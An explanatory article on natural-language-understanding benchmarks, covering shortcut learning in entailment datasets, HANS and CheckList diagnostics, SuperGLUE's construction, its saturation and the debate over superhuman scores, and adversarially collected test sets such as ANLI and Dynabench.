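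The clues come from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. To write a false statement, they often added a negative, so "nobody", "no" and "never" suggest contradiction. To write a neutral statement, one that might be true, they often added a reason or purpose, as in "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." To write a true statement, they made the premise vaguer, so "animal", "outdoors" and "at least" suggest entailment. The instructions probably encouraged these habits, since the sample answers for a premise about two running dogs included "animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Length is also a clue, because half of SNLI's hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral.

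Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into "easy" examples, which the classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They retrained three strong entailment models and scored them on both parts.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
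| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

(The MultiNLI figures are for the same-genre test set.)

The models lose 20 to 30 points on the hard examples, so the overall scores overstate their skill at entailment. But they were not relying on the hypothesis alone, because a model that did would do very badly on the hard examples, where the clues in the hypothesis mislead. Gururangan and colleagues also warn against deleting the easy examples. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, "no" would become a sign of the other two labels. Some of the clues also reflect real facts about meaning, such as that a dog is an animal.

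*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) extended the test to ten entailment datasets. On six of them, a classifier trained only on the hypotheses clearly beat always guessing the most common label. Wang and colleagues ran the same check on GLUE's diagnostic set, where such classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance.

The problem remains when language models write the sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could label entailment data from three language models without using the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also worked better on another model's sentences than on SNLI, so the models may write in similar ways.

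*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to pairs that a hypothesis-only model already labels confidently. Dropping this correction changed accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. The ordinary test set has the same artifacts as the training set, so avoiding them does little to raise the score.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

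Some shortcuts do use both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that entailment models trained on MNLI had learned three of them:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any sentence made from its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced".
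- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. This wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to entail "The artist slept".

MNLI's training data encourages models to learn these heuristics. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Those 261 are less than 0.1% of the training set. If the test set is similar, a model that gets every such case wrong loses less than a tenth of a point, which is too little to notice in its GLUE score.

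The HANS test is built from sentence templates. For each of three shortcuts a model might use, five templates produce examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and five produce examples where it gives the wrong one. Each template produces 1,000 examples, for 30,000 in all. The vocabulary is plain and every sentence is plausible, so a model can't succeed by noticing that one sentence is odd. The labels are entailment and non-entailment, and chance accuracy is 50%.

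McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI. All four were almost always correct where the shortcuts give the right answer, but their accuracy was below 10% in most cases where the shortcuts fail. BERT did best on lexical overlap, but it always wrongly predicted that "The judge called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the judge".

People found the test harder than MNLI but did not make the same mistakes as the models. Crowdworkers scored 76% on a sample, and three linguists scored 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%) items. If they had used the shortcuts, they would have failed nearly all the non-entailment items.

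### CheckList

HANS tests for three specific faults in one task. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, offered a general method called CheckList, borrowed from the way software engineers test programs. The tester lists the abilities that a task calls for, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A **minimum functionality test** is a batch of simple examples with known answers.
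- An **invariance test** changes something that should not matter, such as a typo or a person's name, and checks that the answer stays the same.
- A **directional test** makes a change with a known effect. For instance, adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

Templates with lists of words to fill the gaps turn one idea into hundreds of examples.

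Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to two models fine-tuned on QQP, GLUE's task of deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. BERT-base had 91.1% accuracy on QQP and RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same type, had 91.3%, both well above the crowdworkers' accuracy. The table gives the share of examples each model got wrong.

| Pair of questions | Correct answer | BERT failures (%) | RoBERTa failures (%) |
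|---|---|---|---|
| Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? / Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm? | Different | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| Is Jordan Perry an advisor? / Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor? | Different | 61.8 | 96.8 |
| How can I become more optimistic? / How can I become less pessimistic? | Same | 69.4 | 100.0 |
| Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | Same | 65.8 | 98.6 |
| Does Danielle support Alyssa? / Is Danielle supported by Alyssa? | Different | 97.4 | 100.0 |
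| How can I become a biased person? / How can I become a person who is not biased? | Different | 18.6 | 0.0 |

BERT and RoBERTa score 0.2 points apart on QQP, but they fail on different things. BERT nearly always treats "before" and "after" as interchangeable, while RoBERTa does so about a third of the time. RoBERTa is worse than BERT at telling the present from the past.

Tests with this method also showed that commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon misclassified 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." RoBERTa, trained on GLUE's film reviews, misclassified 7%.

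Some of the sentiment failures are less serious than they look. BERT failed on 95% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but it was trained on GLUE's film-review task, which has only two labels, positive and negative. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the model gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds, but its training had not taught it to give neutral sentences probabilities in that range.

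### Failures that come from the training data

A model can fail a diagnostic because its design cannot handle the phenomenon or because its training examples never called for it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They take a trained model that fails a challenge test, train it a little more on a small number of examples from that test, and measure it again on both the challenge test and the original one. There are three main outcomes:

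1. The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model could learn the missing pattern easily.
2. Neither score changes much. The weakness probably lies in the model.
3. The score on the original test falls. The two datasets probably conflict in some way, for example because one has artifacts that the other lacks.

Researchers gave models a small amount of extra training on entailment tests that others had made by altering MultiNLI pairs. One test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers the share of words it has in common with the premise. Another adds "and false is not true", which introduces a negation. Neither addition changes the correct label, but both lowered the models' scores. After training on 100 extra examples, ESIM recovered more than 90% of the lost accuracy on both tests and still did well on MultiNLI. Similar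 training did not help with misspelled words, even for a version of ESIM that reads words letter by letter.

The third outcome occurred on a test of numerical reasoning. ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but it probably did not learn arithmetic from so few. In the test, 35% of hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules of this sort score above 80%. The challenge test had artifacts too, and ESIM's accuracy on MultiNLI fell as it learned them.

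McCoy and colleagues had done something similar with HANS, on a larger scale. They added 30,000 examples with the same structure to MNLI's training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Other research had found that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues concluded that MNLI had not taught it to use that knowledge for entailment. But when they left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT handled some of the missing types and failed on others. In one case it scored 0% on passive premises that did entail the hypothesis, apparently because it had learned the opposite shortcut, that a passive premise never entails anything.

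Failing HANS is a reason not to treat a model's high MNLI score as a sign of understanding, because the score describes the model as trained, including its shortcuts. The failure does not prove that a BERT-like network cannot learn the grammar that HANS tests.

### What a good diagnostic score proves

SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, kept the diagnostic set but merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "not entailment". Systems label the examples with the model they trained on RTE, and the score is an ordinary Matthews correlation. SuperGLUE also added a second diagnostic, Winogender, which tests for gender bias in how systems interpret pronouns. Its examples come in pairs that differ only in the pronoun's gender, and the system decides whether the pronoun refers to a particular person in the sentence. The gender parity score is the percentage of pairs for which the system gives the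 same answer to both examples.

A system can get a parity score of 100% on Winogender by always giving the same answer. BERT's parity score was 97.8, but its accuracy was 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Wang and colleagues say that the test has "only positive predictive value". A poor score is clear evidence of gender bias, but a good score does not rule it out, because the bias may appear in situations the test does not cover. Other diagnostics have the same limit. HANS, for example, covers three shortcuts, and a model that passes may rely on a different one.

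Teams also have little reason to take diagnostics seriously when the scores do not count towards rank. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes Vega v2, a model from a lab at the Chinese retailer JD.com and several universities that took first place on SuperGLUE in October 2022. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) lists the diagnostic scores of the top five systems. The table adds two of SuperGLUE's own baselines from 2019.

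| System | SuperGLUE average | Diagnostic set (correlation × 100) | Gender parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vega v2 | 91.3 | −0.4 | 100.0 |
| ST-MoE-32B | 91.2 | 72.3 | 96.1 |
| Turing NLR v5 | 90.9 | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 90.6 | 68.6 | 92.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 90.4 | 72.9 | 95.5 |
| Human baseline | 89.8 | 76.6 | 99.3 |
| BERT with extra training (2019) | 71.5 | 38.0 | 99.4 |
| Bag of words (2019) | 44.3 | −0.4 | 100.0 |

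Vega v2 has the same two diagnostic scores as the bag-of-words baseline, which averages a text's word vectors and ignores word order. But Vega v2 had the highest RTE score of the five, 96.0%, and submissions are supposed to answer the diagnostic questions with their RTE model. A model that good at entailment is very unlikely to do no better than chance on more entailment questions.

The most likely explanation is that the team did not run the model on the diagnostics and uploaded filler in which nearly every answer was the same. This would give a correlation near zero and perfect gender parity. This is an inference from the scores, because Zhong and colleagues' results tables cover only the eight tasks that count towards the average. The diagnostic scores did not affect Vega v2's rank.

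Gender parity was lower for the other four leading systems than for the 2019 baselines. The lower scores probably do not mean that these systems were more biased, because the baselines were mostly guessing, and a guess that ignores the pronoun does not change with its gender. But PaLM scored 95.5, so its answer changed with the pronoun's gender in about one pair in 22.

### Whether robustness comes with accuracy

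The diagnostic scores in the table rise with the average, except for Vega v2's. Between 2019 and 2022, the best SuperGLUE average rose from 71.5 to above 90, and the correlation on the diagnostic set rose from 38.0 to 72.9. The human score of 76.6 comes from only 100 examples and has a margin of error of several points, so the best of these systems may have matched the crowdworkers.

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that has mastered a task normally becomes reliable on it too, so researchers can put less effort into measuring robustness separately. They tested nine openly available models on six datasets, ranging from film reviews and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage, also part of SuperGLUE) to graduate-level science problems. They took 100 examples from each dataset and asked each question in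 24 ways, using changes such as paraphrases, different sample questions in the prompt or random added characters. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer to all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If their errors had fallen at random, they would have done so for 33% to 54%. Some models with similar accuracy still differed in robustness. On BoolQ, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one percentage point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

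This is good evidence about robustness to changes in wording that preserve meaning. HANS and the hardest CheckList tests instead change the meaning while keeping the words almost the same. A model that relies on word overlap can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong every time "before" replaces "after". In the CheckList tests for QQP, Ribeiro and colleagues made harmless changes, such as a typo, a synonym or the same new name in both questions, and BERT and RoBERTa changed their answers in 2% to 18% of cases. On many of the tests where a small change alters the meaning, both models failed more than 90% of the time.

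Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to changes of meaning or to deliberate attacks, and they did not test closed models because of the cost. HANS and CheckList are public, so recent models may have seen them in training. A high score on either would therefore be weaker evidence today than it was in 2020. Testing models on new sentences of the same kind would be fairer.

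## SuperGLUE: tasks chosen because models failed them

After models outscored crowdworkers on GLUE, Wang and colleagues built its successor, SuperGLUE, from tasks that people did well and BERT did badly. Like GLUE, SuperGLUE has hidden test labels, a public leaderboard and an overall score that is the unweighted mean of the task scores.

### Thirty proposals, eight tasks

SuperGLUE kept two tasks from GLUE, RTE and WNLI, because they were the hardest for models. WNLI went back to its original form, the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC). For the other tasks, the researchers asked others in the field for suggestions and received about 30.

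SuperGLUE turned down many candidate tasks because of their licences. Medical texts, for example, are usually available only with the owners' permission. The selection criteria also included public training data, an automatic metric that agrees with human judgement, and a simple format. SuperGLUE excluded QuAC, a collection of questions asked in conversation, because its format might have led entrants to spend their effort on a special model for it.

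The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on each remaining task, paid crowdworkers to do the same task, and compared the scores. They dropped tasks that the workers could not learn from short instructions and tasks on which BERT came too close to them. These are some of the rejects:

| Rejected task | BERT | People | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki: paraphrases made tricky by scrambling words | 91.9 | 84 | Accuracy |
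| Quora Insincere Questions: is this a sincere question? | 67.2 | 66.7 | F1 |
| GAP: which of two names does a pronoun refer to? | 91.0 | 94.9 | F1 |
| Query Well-Formedness: is this search query a proper question? | 82.3 | 88.4 | Accuracy |
| Ultrafine Entity Typing: does this label fit this phrase? | 55.0 | 60.2 | F1 |

People outperformed BERT by a wide margin on SuperGLUE at launch partly because the researchers had removed the tasks on which the margin was narrow. They also judged difficulty by BERT's performance in 2019, so the tasks they kept were not necessarily hard for a model with a different design or more training data.

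### The eight tasks

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Test examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Is the answer to this question about a passage yes or no? | 9,427 | 3,245 | Accuracy |
| CB | Does the writer think this clause is true, false or neither? | 250 | 250 | Accuracy and F1 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect? | 400 | 500 | Accuracy |
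| MultiRC | Which of these answers about a paragraph are correct? | 5,100 | 1,800 | F1 and exact match |
| ReCoRD | Which name from a news story fills this gap? | 101,000 | 10,000 | F1 and exact match |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from the other? | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WiC | Does this word have the same sense in two sentences? | 6,000 | 1,400 | Accuracy |
| WSC | Does this pronoun refer to this noun? | 554 | 146 | Accuracy |

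Several inputs are longer than GLUE's single sentences and pairs. In one MultiRC example, a girl called Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. The first friend can't come because she is sick, but on the day all five turn up. The question is whether the sick friend recovered, and the system must mark each of five possible answers as true or false:

- Yes, she recovered (true)
- No (false)
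- Yes (true)
- No, she didn't recover (false)
- Yes, she was at Susan's party (true)

No single sentence gives the answer. The system has to combine the friend's illness with the later statement that everyone came.

MultiRC has two metrics, F1 and exact match. Suppose a system accepts the three correct answers and also accepts "No". It has made four of the five decisions correctly, and its F1 score on this question alone would be 86. Its exact match score would be 0, because exact match counts a question only when every decision is right.

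### Scores at launch

SuperGLUE came out in May 2019. Always guessing the most common answer scored 47.1, BERT 69.0 and people 89.8, so BERT was about halfway between guessing and the human score. Wang and colleagues also tested BERT++, a version with extra training on a larger related dataset for four of the tasks, and it scored 71.5. In this table and the next, the score for a task with two metrics is their mean.

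| Task | Most common answer | BERT++ | People | Human lead over BERT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.3 | 79.0 | 89.0 | 10.0 |
| CB | 35.1 | 87.6 | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| COPA | 50.0 | 73.8 | 100.0 | 26.2 |
| MultiRC | 30.7 | 47.1 | 66.9 | 19.8 |
| ReCoRD | 33.0 | 71.7 | 91.5 | 19.8 |
| RTE | 50.3 | 79.0 | 93.6 | 14.6 |
| WiC | 50.0 | 69.5 | 80.0 | 10.5 |
| WSC | 65.1 | 64.3 | 100.0 | 35.7 |
| Average | 47.1 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 18.3 |

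Wang and colleagues expected these gaps to be "challenging to close". People scored perfectly on WSC and COPA, while BERT did slightly worse on WSC than a program that always gives the same answer. The small training sets were another reason to hope the benchmark would last, since only ReCoRD has more than 10,000 examples.

### Twenty months to the human score

| Date | System | SuperGLUE score |
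|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT++ | 71.5 |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | 84.6 |
| October 2019 | T5, from Google | 88.9 |
| 29 December 2020 | DeBERTa, a single model | 89.9 |
| 5 January 2021 | T5 + Meena, from Google | 90.2 |
| 6 January 2021 | DeBERTa, several models combined | 90.3 |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE-32B, from Google | 91.2 |
| October 2022 | Vega v2 | 91.3 |

Within five months of SuperGLUE's launch, T5, the 11-billion-parameter model that Google's researchers described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), closed 17.4 of the 18.3 points between BERT++ and the human baseline. It scored 93.8 on WSC, the task with the widest gap at launch, reducing that gap from 36 points to 6. Closing the remaining 0.9 points overall took more than another year.

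Either Microsoft or Google was first to beat the human score on SuperGLUE, depending on whether a lead of a tenth of a point counts. *DeBERTa* (2020), by Microsoft researchers, dates the first machine score above the human one to 29 December 2020, when a single 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 89.9 against 89.8 for humans. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, credits Google, whose T5 + Meena scored 90.2 a day before Microsoft's combined models reached 90.3.

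Microsoft announced that DeBERTa "surpasses human performance" and called this a milestone toward general AI. In the same announcement, it conceded that the model was nowhere near human understanding of language, because people can do a new task after few or no examples, while DeBERTa needed training on each one.

The scores by task give another reason for caution.

| Task | People | DeBERTa, combined (January 2021) | Vega v2 (October 2022) |
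|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| CB | 97.4 | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | 66.9 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Average | 89.8 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
| Average without MultiRC | 93.1 | 92.3 | 93.6 |

In January 2021 DeBERTa was behind people on five of the eight tasks. It led on average because it was nine points ahead on MultiRC, and without that task people were still 0.7 points ahead. On GLUE, a single task had the opposite effect, keeping people in front for a while after models had caught up on the rest. By October 2022, Vega v2 was half a point ahead of people on SuperGLUE even without MultiRC.

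### The plateau near 91

By January 2021, Samuel Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's designers, saw no reason to expect the benchmark to detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. No successor was planned for the near future, although SuperGLUE's datasets had been among the hardest freely available only two years earlier.

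The leaderboard that Zhong and colleagues copied on 8 October 2022 supports his claim. Seven systems scored above the human score, all between 90.3 and 91.3. Vega v2 led ST-MoE-32B by about 0.1 points. One more correct answer on WSC, which has 146 test items, adds nearly that much to the average.

Vega v2 has 6 billion parameters and scored 0.9 points higher than Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion. Zhong and colleagues inferred that making models larger may not be worthwhile. The scores could be explained at least as well by SuperGLUE having too little room for improvement left to show what a larger model could do. On WiC, for instance, T5 scored 76.9 in 2019, and three years later no system in the top ten had scored above 77.9.

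Vega v2 may have broken SuperGLUE's rules, which forbid any use of unlabelled test data in developing a system. To bridge the difference between the training and test sets on some tasks, Zhong and colleagues used "transductive" fine-tuning, in which a trained model labels further examples and then trains on its own labels. They do not specify where those examples came from, but in transductive methods they are usually the test inputs themselves.

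The SuperGLUE leaderboard has had no meaningful new submissions since late 2022, according to the *GLUE & SuperGLUE* page on CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark records. The developers of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Llama have not entered their models.

The top systems were each trained on the benchmark's own labelled examples. ChatGPT, a general chatbot, answered without any such training and did much worse at first. In early 2023 results collected by Declerck and colleagues, it scored 58.0 on COPA, 64.6 on WiC and 85.2 on RTE. Those figures are too old to describe today's chatbots.

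SuperGLUE is still useful for models in development. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), a study of how much text a model should see at once during pretraining, uses SuperGLUE as an intermediate test between predicting the next word and answering multiple-choice questions from memory, to check whether what the model learned in pretraining transfers to structured language tasks.

### Testing the word "superhuman"

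Declerck and colleagues found that at least one of the five best systems beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests, including the two diagnostic sets. One of the six, the gender parity test, should not count, because only Vega v2 beat people on it, apparently with filler answers. The other five are BoolQ, CB, MultiRC, ReCoRD and RTE.

The human scores came from several groups of researchers, who worked in different ways.

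| Test | Items that people answered | Items in the full test | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3,245 | $23.75 |
| CB | 100 | 250 | $23.75 |
| COPA | 100 | 500 | $23.75 |
| Two diagnostic sets | 100 each | 1,104 and 356 | $23.75 |
| WSC | 146 | 146 | $23.75 |
| RTE | 500 | 3,000 | $17 |
| WiC | 300 | 1,400 | Not given |
| MultiRC | 166 questions | 166 questions | Not given |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 10,000 | $3.60 |

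(Declerck and colleagues treat the MultiRC score as covering the full test, but Wang and colleagues note that it comes from a subset.)

Small samples make the human scores imprecise, but not biased towards people or models. On BoolQ, the human score of 89 out of 100 has a standard error of about three points, so the best system's 92.4 is not clearly better. The perfect human score on COPA is also uncertain, since workers who were right 97% of the time would get 100 out of 100 about once in 20 attempts. Combining the errors for all eight tasks gives the human average a standard error of roughly 0.6 points. DeBERTa's lead of 0.1 points, or 0.5 for the combined models, is therefore too small to show that it had passed people, but Vega v2's lead of 1.5 points is probably not due to chance.

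For most SuperGLUE tests, the human answer is the majority vote of five workers, which probably raises the human score, as it did on GLUE. The human score of 80.0 on WiC is instead an average of individual scores, which ranged from 79 to 82. Majority voting would probably have raised that score and widened the human lead on the task.

Low pay may have made workers careless, which would have lowered the human scores. DeBERTa's lead was largest on ReCoRD, where workers were poorly paid, and MultiRC, whose pay rate nobody published. Google's T5 team suspected instead that the metrics for these two tasks favour machine answers. Neither explanation has direct evidence, but either would be enough to overturn DeBERTa's half-point overall lead.

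### Wrong labels

Some of the official answers are wrong or inconsistent. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "yes". A MultiRC passage says that the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt died aged 81. "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are labeled correct but "81" is labeled incorrect, so a person who reads the passage correctly cannot get an exact match on that question.

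As with GLUE's Quora questions, errors like these lower human scores more than those of trained systems, because the workers Wang and colleagues hired saw at most 30 practice examples per task.

Declerck and colleagues found their examples by reading through the data, so these show that errors exist but not how common they are. Some of their complaints are also doubtful. For example, they object that in CB "I don't think they should abolish it" does not make "they should abolish it" false. But the task in CB is to judge what the speaker believes, and someone who says this normally means that it should stay.

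Their evidence on WiC comes partly from an experiment at a conference, where they showed 25 participants six WiC pairs and asked whether the word had the same sense in both sentences. On three pairs, most participants disagreed with the official label. For example, WiC labels "fall" as having the same sense in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", but 17 people thought the senses differed and only 7 agreed with the label. All three pairs also appear in the researchers' own list of problematic WiC items, so the experiment can't give an error rate for the dataset. It does suggest why WiC scores stopped rising at about 78, since a system can't reliably predict labels that people disagree on.

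Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability, but that they cannot claim the opposite either. That seems right for 2022, though a narrower claim still holds. After training on each task's examples, the best systems reproduced SuperGLUE's labels about as well as small groups of crowdworkers with brief instructions. On ReCoRD, the systems did better by up to 4.7 F1 points over 10,000 questions. That gap is far too large to be chance, but the crowdworkers' low pay, $3.60 an hour, might explain it. On COPA, WiC and WSC, people matched the systems or did slightly better.

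### Simple rules on the Russian version

A good score can also come from regularities in the data. Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues (2021), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks*, tested this on a Russian benchmark modelled on SuperGLUE. They read the training data and wrote simple rules for the benchmark's nine tasks, without a language model. One rule answers "no" to any yes-or-no question that begins "is it true" and was right 89% of the time on the validation data. Another answers "no" to yes-or-no questions of more than five words and was right 71% of the time. Where no rule applied, the program gave the most common answer. Scores on this benchmark run from 0 to 1, and the table shows four of the tasks and the average.

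| Task | Most common answer | Rules | Best model, May 2021 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns (from WSC) | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.840 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.503 | 0.642 | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| Entailment | 0.513 | 0.549 | 0.871 | 0.920 |
| Cause or effect (from COPA) | 0.498 | 0.478 | 0.908 | 0.982 |
| Average of all nine | 0.374 | 0.468 | 0.679 | 0.811 |

The rules beat one of the smaller Russian GPT-3 models, tied with another and came close to BERT. On the pronoun task, about half the systems on the leaderboard had exactly the score a program gets by always answering "false", and the few that answered differently did worse. Their places on the leaderboard were therefore not evidence of understanding.

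Iazykova and colleagues also argue that shortcuts probably explain much of the best models' scores. They acknowledge that they have no direct proof, and their own results suggest otherwise on several tasks. The rules were no better than guessing on cause and effect, where the best model scored 0.908. On entailment, the rules beat always choosing the most common answer by less than four points, while the best model beat it by 36. Large models could still have found subtler patterns than the researchers did. Checking whether the models and the rules get the same questions right is one way to find out, but the researchers leave that for later work.

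## Dynabench: test questions written to fool the current model

GLUE and SuperGLUE had fixed questions, so once models caught up, researchers had to build a new benchmark. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues tried to make a test that could keep getting harder. They asked people to write entailment examples while a strong model answered them live, and they built the test from the examples the model got wrong. Then they trained a stronger model and repeated the process.

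### One round of collection

1. A crowdworker receives a short passage, which serves as the premise, and a label such as "contradiction". The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. The model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability it gave to each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why it might have failed, and two other people check the label. If they disagree, a third breaks the tie. The researchers discard pairs that remain in dispute.
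4. The researchers build the test set only from checked examples that the model got wrong. The training set also includes examples it got right.
5. They train a stronger model on all the data so far, and the next round starts with that model and new passages.

Workers earned a bonus for each checked example that fooled the model. One worker had to contradict a passage explaining that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model labeled it an entailment. Another passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The model failed to label "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field" as an entailment.

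### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues built the ANLI dataset in three rounds. The first round used a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. The other two used several RoBERTa models, with one picked at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The passages came from Wikipedia, and the third round added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides.

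| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that workers tried to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Share of examples that fooled the model and passed the check (%) | 18.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Test accuracy of the model that workers tried to fool (%) | 0.0 | 19.3 | 20.4 |
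| BERT, trained on all rounds (%) | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet, trained on all rounds (%) | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on all rounds (%) | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

Random guessing scores 33%. This BERT model scored zero in round 1 because the test contains only examples that it got wrong. In the later rounds, one copy of RoBERTa could sometimes correctly answer an example that had fooled another copy.

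The models became harder to fool. On Wikipedia passages, the share of checked examples that fooled them fell from 18.3% to 8.1% and then 6.9%. The overall share rose slightly in round 3 because that round added new kinds of text. Training on the new data did not lower RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI, which stayed at about 91%.

The method did not remove all annotation artifacts. A RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the model that was also given the passages. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard the tests were for the full model. But guessing would score about 33%, so the workers' phrasing must still have hinted at the correct labels.

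### The Dynabench platform

Facebook turned the method into a public website, Dynabench, in September 2020. Meta AI's launch announcement, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), claimed that "the process cannot saturate", because a new round can begin whenever models catch up. It compared the method to an oral exam, where a student who has memorized facts must still answer unexpected questions.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) motivated the Dynabench platform with a chart of how quickly models had overtaken people on earlier benchmarks. They also reported results for its first four tasks.

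| Task | Rounds | Examples | Share that fooled the model and passed the check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2 |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9 |

Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing these rates across tasks, because the models and interfaces differed. The entailment figure is also hard to reconcile with ANLI, where the rate over three rounds was 9.5%. The fourth round added only about 1,000 examples, too few to explain the difference, so the two papers probably count errors differently.

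Each task had its own procedure. For sentiment, workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied examples than workers who wrote from scratch. For hate speech, the researchers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. After four rounds, their model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, so the improvement carried over to examples not written to fool it.

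The approach costs more than ordinary data collection. An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. The cost should also rise as models improve, because workers need more attempts to fool them. Kiela and colleagues were betting that the tests would last long enough to justify the extra cost.

### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that the existing benchmarks were broken, including those that Bowman had helped to build. But they argued that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, and proposed four criteria instead:

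1. **Validity.** If one system clearly beats another on the benchmark, it should be better at the task. The test therefore has to cover the full range of language and skills that the task involves, without artifacts that let a system score well in some other way.
2. **Reliable annotation.** The labels should be correct, and the benchmark should allow for examples on which careful people disagree. Their example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some regulators have said yes.
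3. **Statistical power.** The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference between systems that matters. The more accurate the systems, the more examples this takes.
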